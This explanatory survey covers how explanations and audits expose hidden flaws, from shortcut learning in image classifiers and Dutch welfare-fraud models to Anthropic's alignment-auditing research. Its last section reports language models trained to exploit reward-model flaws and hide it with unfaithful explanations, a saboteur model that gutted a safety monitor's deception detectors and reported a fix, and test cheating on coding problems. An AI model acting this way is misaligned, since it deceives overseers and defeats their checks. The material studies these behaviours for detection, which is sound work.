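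SpRAy sorted the older classifier's heatmaps for horses into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. This confirmed that relying on the tag was a general strategy and not an accident of a few images.

For aeroplanes, SpRAy found a new fault, this time in the neural network. The network requires square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges. Aeroplane pictures mostly had plain blue padding from the sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

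Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy with little data and a shortcut that almost always accompanied its class. They found that it performs poorly with complex features and when the shortcut and class appear separately in very few images. Models are also most likely to learn strong shortcuts like this one, so clustering may be least reliable for the shortcuts that auditors most need to find.

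### Testing whether attributions reveal an unsuspected shortcut

The horse classifier shows that an explanation can expose a shortcut, but not how often the same method would miss one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts themselves so that they knew what the explanations should reveal. Their models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that appeared only on images of one class. The tag is a realistic choice, since Delzer and Bender describe a model that used hospital-specific markers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays.

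To confirm that a model used the cue, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model reassigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, they counted it as a shortcut model. A normal model had to reassign fewer than 10% for every cue. They then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods using a visual similarity measure, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

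| Heatmaps compared | Result an auditor would want | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's heatmap and an ideal one marking only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut and normal model, on images without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut and normal model, on images with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row covers the easy case, where the auditor already has an image containing the cue. The methods located the tag fairly well but failed on the blur, which has no clear outline to highlight.

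The second row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the cue and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this person. Their conclusion is convincing for the method that scored 0.75 for the tag, since its heatmaps for the two models look nearly the same. The other three methods scored below 0.4, so their heatmaps differed between the models. However, an auditor normally has no clean model for comparison, and a slightly unusual heatmap of a hand wouldn't reveal a tag that isn't in the picture.

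The methods could also lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. When a normal model received an X-ray with a tag, its heatmap resembled the ideal one for a shortcut model, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. Guided Backpropagation, the method that located the tag best, also had the highest scores in this test. The scores aren't false-positive rates, so they don't show how many sound models an auditor would reject.

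Adebayo and colleagues also tested a concept method, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the researchers tested for them. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign of a shortcut. A third method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It could help only if the auditor chose a test image with the cue and noticed the same cue in the top-ranked images.

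Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Those who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave models that relied on shortcuts a median rating of 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations seem to have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among those who had been warned, only the group given the concept method rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

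### Newer tests

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged this pessimistic result, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Later experiments support both sides.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test in which a varying share of the dog pictures in a training set had a coloured patch. As that share rose, more of the highest-scoring pixels in ship pictures with the patch fell inside the patch. The experimenters had chosen pictures with the patch, so the test confirms that attribution can locate a known cue, as in the first row of the table above.

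*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) came closer to the auditor's problem, because nobody had to tell its software which cue to look for. The researchers trained sound classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Their software found the short stretches of sound that mattered most to each prediction, had six audio models describe them, and used a language model to extract descriptions that recurred across 30 clips. It kept a description if at least three of the six models supported it.

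The team tested the classifiers with and without the accompanying sound to determine which shortcuts they had learned. When women's speech was absent, recall for liquid sounds fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Recall is the share of cases of a class that a classifier finds, averaged here over the target class and all the others. By this test, the classifiers had learned four of the five possible shortcuts. The software clearly named three of them, including laughter as a shortcut for applause. For the fourth, wind in bird recordings, it produced only "continuous sound". It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one.

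This is the best recent evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, although the test was small and used sounds that are easy to name. The researchers also knew which descriptions to count as correct. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to work out that "explosion" was a misheard burst of applause and that "beep" may have been music cut off abruptly. Bolaños and colleagues consider "beep" and "crowd noise" signs of further shortcuts because many of the clips had music or crowd labels. But the presence of those sounds doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

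Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers strengthened a planted shortcut in steps and checked whether concept explanations gave less weight to the real content of the images. None of the three versions of an existing method did so reliably on both datasets. On one dataset, one version gave the real content the most weight when the classifier relied entirely on the shortcut. Only the researchers' own method passed, and it still needs an independent test. *Probing the Probes* (2025) identifies one possible cause, which is that a detector trained to recognise a concept inside a model can be accurate while responding to something that accompanies the concept. An auditor who uses such a detector to look for shortcuts may therefore be relying on a shortcut in the detector itself.

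### What it takes to recognise a wrong rule

The asthma rule was easy to question because it appeared in the model in terms that doctors use. A heatmap shows only a location, so someone had to examine the photographs to find out what was in the corner. The blurred background was even harder to identify because it wasn't confined to one spot in the image.

Even when an explanation shows a model's rule clearly, a reviewer needs to know how people will use the model to judge whether the rule is acceptable. The older classifier in the horse study also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane. Relying on water may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for finding wrecks, and the heatmap is the same in both cases.

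An experiment then has to show that the model uses the suspected cue. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a procedure for text classifiers. Suppose a classifier that identifies complaints seems to rely on the word "refund". The tester takes messages that contain the word but are not complaints, and counts how often the classifier labels them as complaints. If the rate is clearly higher than for messages without the word, the tester alters the texts to see whether the word itself changes the answer.

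This kind of experiment would add little for the pneumonia model. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record would raise her predicted risk, but the curve already shows that. Only information about treatment can explain why asthmatics survived, and researchers can't ethically withhold intensive care to find out. Caruana and colleagues knew how hospitals had treated asthmatics, so they could call that rule wrong. They had only a suspicion about the rules for chronic lung disease and chest pain, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited the model.

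## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained models to select welfare cases for investigation and later withdrew them. Rotterdam applied a complex model to people who already received benefits, while Amsterdam tried an interpretable one on new applications.

### How Rotterdam's model selected people

Dutch municipalities pay a benefit called *bijstand* to residents who can work but have no job and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. The law requires municipalities to re-examine recipients periodically, but no more than once every two years. Rotterdam, which had about 30,000 recipients, selected some at random and others because of tips or themed investigations, such as one covering all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. In 2017 it also began using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to select recipients.

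Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that later obtained the model, describes it as a gradient boosting machine, the same type as the boosted trees in the pneumonia study. It had 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. The 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood, missed appointments and caseworkers' subjective notes, some of them about physical appearance. The model scored each recipient from 0 to 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and referred those at the top for investigation, about 1,000 people in an average year.

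Some investigations only checked documents such as bank statements. In others, investigators visited people's homes and reportedly searched their laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. The model was trained on earlier investigations, where the "fraud" label also covered unintentional mistakes.

### What the court of audit found

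*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 report by the Rotterdam Court of Audit on the city's use of algorithms. The court found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system and that the welfare department had not adequately justified its ethical choices. The department also didn't tell recipients when the fraud model had selected them. In 2019, the model led to 22% of fraud investigations.

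The court also warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to unwanted discrimination. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. A 2023 story by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Pulitzer Center, links the decision to the auditors' findings. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had also found bias in its own tests and couldn't eliminate it.

### What journalists found inside the model

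Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material from Rotterdam. The city handed over the model and its code but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, and sent charts summarising each input instead. The file behind the charts accidentally contained the real records, without names or postcodes, so the journalists could run the model on them.

They treated the highest-scoring 10% of records as high risk, as the city's own code did, and applied two tests:

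Simple parity: P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Controlled parity: P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Here d = 1 means a high-risk score, G is a person's group, and C is their other characteristics. In the first test, the journalists compared the real records of, say, men and women to measure how the groups' scores differed. In the second, they isolated the effect of a single input. For gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores.

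Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was 1.09, so most of the difference came from characteristics that often accompany parenthood. Language had a larger direct effect. People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be high risk as those who had, and still more than 1.5 times as likely when only that input differed. When the journalists changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, weak speakers were 2.22 times as likely to be high risk as strong speakers.

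The two tests sometimes gave opposite results. In an artificial dataset that imitated the real one, men were slightly more likely than women to be high risk, yet changing a person's gender to female raised the score. An auditor who checked only group rates would have missed this effect. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, only the group rates showed the gap, so auditors need both tests.

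Age was by far the most important input, and younger people received higher scores. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset would have had about 880, so the model was trained on little data about the people whose age raised their scores most.

Characteristics could also reinforce one another. A profile the journalists called a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be scored as high risk as the profile of a single Dutch man.

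The model was not very accurate either. According to Rotterdam's internal evaluation, it was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. About 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken a rule. If the two figures are comparable, about 32% of the people the model selected had broken one.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of individual investigations, so it could not calculate how often the model wrongly flagged women or young people. It also had to use the training data, which did not represent all recipients. Rotterdam nevertheless accepted the overall findings. The city's code contained a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

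### Whether explanations would have helped in Rotterdam

Buszydlik and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied Rotterdam's welfare fraud scores, though their abstract refers only to "a major Dutch city". The city declined their request for an interview, so they relied on public documents and the published model. They asked whether explanations, even at their best, could reduce five hazards. They did not show explanations to officials or recipients.

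| Hazard | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Biased or unsuitable input data | Not enough, because people must decide which inputs are acceptable |
| Officials can't interpret the scores | Partly |
| Recipients don't know that a model selected them | No, the city has to tell them |
| Recipients find it hard to contest their selection | Partly, if they learn what they can change |
| The city repeatedly investigates the same person | No, someone has to check how often it happens |

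Rotterdam's data scientists had given officials a ranking of the inputs by importance. The number of people sharing the recipient's living costs and the number of missed appointments ranked next after age. The ranking doesn't show how inputs combine. Buszydlik and colleagues considered partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one or two inputs. But 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, and the journalists' profile of a single mother involved about five inputs. The researchers also considered a simpler model that imitates the original, but such a copy never matches it exactly.

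For recipients, the researchers tried counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice suggested similar explanations for credit decisions. When the researchers applied an existing method to Rotterdam's model, some explanations required changes to as many as 70 inputs, which no recipient could act on. Advice to attend appointments would be more practical, although it would not help someone whose score was high because of her age.

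They conclude that explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, and that an interpretable model would not remove the others. With 315 inputs, even a simple formula would be unreadable for most people. Their assessment is theoretical, so it can't establish how officials would have used better explanations. But the point about notification doesn't depend on such evidence, because welfare recipients who don't know about a model can't ask how it scored them.

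### Amsterdam's choice of a readable model

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, explains why. Caseworkers checked every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with errors. It estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

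The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model like the one in the pneumonia study, so staff could see how much each input added to a score. The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and they avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. A score above 0.56 meant an application merited investigation.

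The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations. More than half of these carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

### Measuring bias in Smart Check

The model's curves couldn't show whether it treated nationalities differently, because nationality wasn't an input. To find out, the city needed to know the nationality of the people it had scored and whether their applications had merited investigation. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

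Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes four ways to compare groups and gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
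| Share of flagged applications wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

A model can be fair by the measure the city chose and still have unequal false-positive rates. The figures imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants had submitted sound applications. Suppose the city had reduced wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to 13.7 per 100, the same as for Dutch applicants. Among people with sound applications, 34% of non-Dutch applicants (13.7 out of 40.3) would still have been wrongly flagged for investigation, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants. When the share of sound applications differs between groups,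 a model that makes errors generally can't satisfy all these measures at once.

In the same trial, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

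### How reweighting changed the results

The city then tried to reduce the bias by reweighting the training data, which means counting some records more heavily than others. Suppose the data contains 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 carry the label "investigation-worthy", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 do. A common way to calculate the weights is to count the records as follows:

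| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of cases worth investigating, so the model is less likely to learn patterns that stand in for nationality. The numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted the weights in the same directions.

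After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap grew. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing one characteristic wouldn't guarantee fairness for combinations of characteristics. For example, a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. Testing every combination is difficult because the groups quickly become small.

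### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July.

The accounts also differ on the design. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to the register, an enforcement employee checked applications after the model flagged them, while other staff handled the rest and could still refer cases themselves. Without an independent review of every unflagged application, the city could not reliably estimate the false-negative rate.

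Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that merited investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The bias had reversed since the first trial and now resembled the caseworkers' bias. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations. However, Lighthouse Reports had no simple explanation for the new bias, even though the model's 15 inputs were readable.

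Open Research Amsterdam, a website that presents the city's research, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the final evaluation found better performance than the old method and fewer false positives, but was inconclusive about bias. The journalists' account is more detailed and uses counts that the city calculated at their request. But the journalists couldn't check those counts against individual records, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

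Under either account, the city had no evidence that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

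### What reasons did for caseworkers

The city stated in the register that Smart Check showed which data had led to a label. An enforcement employee first decided whether a flagged application merited investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave advice, and a third made the final decision.

Seeing the reasons for a score could help the first employee reject a bad flag. If the model gave an applicant a high score mainly because she had several addresses on file, the employee might see that she had moved repeatedly after a divorce. With only a score, the employee would have to guess what to look for.

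The same reason could also steer the investigation. An employee who reads "several addresses" may focus on the applicant's living situation, find a small mistake there and conclude that the model was right. The employee might not have looked as hard for mistakes in an unflagged application.

This could also distort the bias tests, because the city counted a flag as wrong only if a person disagreed with it. If the reasons made staff more willing to agree, the number of recorded false positives would fall even though the model had not improved. Any later model trained on those decisions would also be affected.

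The city recognised that staff might trust the model too much, and prepared work instructions and training to prevent this. The register gives no results for these measures, and it doesn't report how often employees rejected a flag because of the reasons they saw. To measure the effect of showing the reasons, the city could have hidden them for a random half of the flagged applications and compared the employees' decisions. It could also have mixed in unflagged applications without telling employees which they were.

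In Rotterdam, by contrast, it is unclear whether investigators knew that the model had selected a person, according to Buszydlik and colleagues. If they didn't, a reason for the selection couldn't have influenced them, but they also couldn't have recognised the model's mistakes.

### The objection of welfare recipients' representatives

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed Smart Check before the pilot began. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and after hearing its comments they reduced the number of inputs and removed age. The council still asked the city in March 2022 to end the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm was disproportionate.

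Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a check catches all 3 fraudulent applications in every 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 97. It flags about 13 applicants, about 10 of whom have committed no fraud. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt if nobody corrects them, and that caseworkers were already screening every applicant.

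But the council questioned whether the city should score applicants at all, and making the model readable doesn't settle that. An applicant may understand that her previous benefits raised her score and still object to the city using them to decide whether to investigate her. A right to challenge the result may not be enough either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

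Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said it had always considered the old process discriminatory too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city was returning to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

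## A language model trained with a hidden objective

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in image models to test whether explanations would reveal them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a similar test that researchers at Anthropic ran on a language model. One group trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it without knowing what to look for.

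### Training the model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers in place of human judges. If the reward model has flaws, the language model may learn to exploit them instead of giving people what they want. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers invented 52 such flaws. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish.

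The training had three stages. First, the model learned about the flaws from synthetic documents that described them. The researchers then trained it to exploit most of the flaws, and finally to conceal that it was doing so. One of the invented flaws was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to the effects of flawed training, which gave a model that aimed for high scores a reason to deny those effects. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated the three stages in a simpler form with the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B.

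Both groups of researchers held back five flaws from the second stage. In the replication, the model also exploited these flaws more often after training, although it had learned about them only from documents. This suggests that the model had learned a general aim rather than just a list of habits. An auditor who reported only the chocolate habit would have found an effect of the objective but not the objective itself.

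### The access each team had

Three teams received a sample of the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that define it, which let them run the model themselves and inspect its internal activity. The fourth team had only API access, so it could send the model messages and read the answers. According to VentureBeat, the first three teams found the hidden objective, while the fourth failed "despite extensive efforts". Marks told the outlet that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits.

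The successful teams had both weights and data, so the result can't show which they needed. Only one team worked without them, and its failure may partly reflect its skill or luck. But the training data gave the other teams an unusual advantage, since it contained documents that described the flaws outright. They still had to find those documents and recognise that they mattered.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

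One way to find them starts inside the model. A single number in a language model's internal activity usually plays a part in many concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In a common version, it approximates the activity x at one layer as:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

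Here x is the list of numbers that the layer produces for one token (a word or part of a word), and b is a constant. Each d is the direction of one feature, a list as long as x, and each f is that feature's strength, which can't be negative. Training adjusts the network to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second pushes most features to zero by penalising their total strength, and λ sets the balance between the two.

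Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, (3, 4), b is zero, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could copy the activity exactly by using the first two features with strengths of 3 and 4, which total 7. It could also use the third feature alone with a strength of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is smaller for the third feature alone, because 5 is less than 7.

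A researcher, or another language model, labels the autoencoder's features by reading the passages on which each one is most active. If a feature's passages were all about how graders score answers, its label might be "scoring by a grader". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong or incomplete, because some features respond to several unrelated things.

### From a feature to the training data

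Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues show how a feature can connect strange behaviour with its source. They added up each feature's strength at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one of their training sets. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, when it recommended a film, and when it urged the user to vote. Each of these seemingly unrelated habits exploited one of the invented flaws. The same feature was active on the training documents that described the flaws.

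An auditor who found those documents would have a hypothesis about the model's behaviour but would still need to test it. To check the chocolate flaw, the auditor could request 100 savoury recipes, count how many contain chocolate, and repeat the test on a version of the model without the special training. The replication team tested flaws in much the same way, using 100 prompts for each flaw and a language model as the judge.

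The auditors in the original game followed a similar route, according to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. They used features to link the model's odd answers to the documents about reward models. Their autoencoder had an advantage because its training had included the synthetic documents. The replication used a standard autoencoder that had never processed them and still found a relevant feature. However, that feature mostly responded to chemistry and technology in the original Llama model, so its label would not have pointed to reward models. The replication team also already knew the answer, did not run a blind game, and was unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

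Semantic search is a simpler way to find relevant training documents. It matches documents by meaning, so a query about chocolate in recipes could return a document about cocoa in sauces. United Nations University reports that it sometimes led to the same discovery as the features and sometimes failed. The auditor has to think of a query, which is hard for someone who hasn't already noticed the chocolate, though they may get a topic from an active feature. Either way, the auditor needs access to the training data, which developers rarely give to outsiders.

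### Questioning the model

Another option is to ask the model to explain its behavior. In one test by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, the model gave a figure both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, and the user asked why. Before the concealment training, its answer cited a flaw in the reward models. After the training, it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, calling the format "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

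The team then had Claude interrogate the model automatically. After the concealment training, confessions fell almost to zero, even when Claude knew the secret.

The original model's concealment training covered the assistant's answers but not messages the model wrote in the role of the user. When researchers made it continue the conversation as the user, "sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans", Marks told VentureBeat. This happened in 1.2% of samples, which would still produce about 12 clues in 1,000 attempts. When they had it complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed something about the reward models. But both techniques essentially failed on the replication, so an auditor can't count on finding this loophole in another model.

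### Agents as auditors

People can play the same auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Automated agents can start each attempt without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools and compare the results.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) describes tests of three agents built at Anthropic. One, an investigator with chat, data search and interpretability tools, played the same game as the human teams. It won only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both data search and interpretability tools were key to winning. In one run, the agent examined the model's internals, hypothesized that the model recommended bottled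 water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model's answers.

Another agent built tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations to look for anything concerning and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review its many transcripts. Bricken and colleagues warn that the investigator's results on the hidden-objective game may be unrepresentative because they had also used the game to develop it.

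### AuditBench

One game with one model is weak evidence about which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour they made four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

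An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling (forcing the opening words of an answer) | 51.6% |
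| The same three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to promote honesty | 22.3% |

In the automated versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. None of the three best tools needed access to the model's internals.

The scoring is generous, since a real auditor who submitted ten guesses would still have to work out which was right. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. That false-positive rate would also matter in a real audit.

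Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. In models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with automated prefilling, which needs no access to internals.

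The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

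### Evidence that the agent failed to use

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent that receives it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They first checked whether each tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour, then measured whether the agent found more hidden behaviours using the tool.

The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why automation made such a difference. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, when it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. It found some behaviours this way but missed others that it would normally have found.

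Relevant evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

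The AuditBench experiment didn't give the same outputs to people, so it can't measure how much more a person would have learned from them. A smaller experiment at Anthropic suggests that people add something. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran a lighter form of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit.

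One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the functions that detected deception and reported that it had fixed the problem. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

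### Internals in a release assessment

Anthropic has since used these methods on models it releases. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In it, Anthropic states that its alignment assessment used sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, as well as attribution graphs, which trace how one internal pattern leads to another. The company described this as an experiment with practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour, alongside tests of sabotage and other risks.

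Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examine what such inspections can establish in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, quoting a claim from a recent system card that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Internal activity related to concealment may support this claim, but it doesn't prove that an intention to conceal caused the model to write the code. The researchers also point out that most case studies in system cards omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. A release assessment may therefore present a finding as evidence from the model's internals when it was already visible in the transcript.

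### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

All these games share a possible flaw. Researchers planted the behaviours with special training, which may leave clues that an unplanned behaviour would not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports such clues in 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow topic. The researchers ran unrelated web text through each model before and after this training, then subtracted the original model's internal activity from the retrained model's. The difference over the first five tokens often revealed the topic. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the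 model, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

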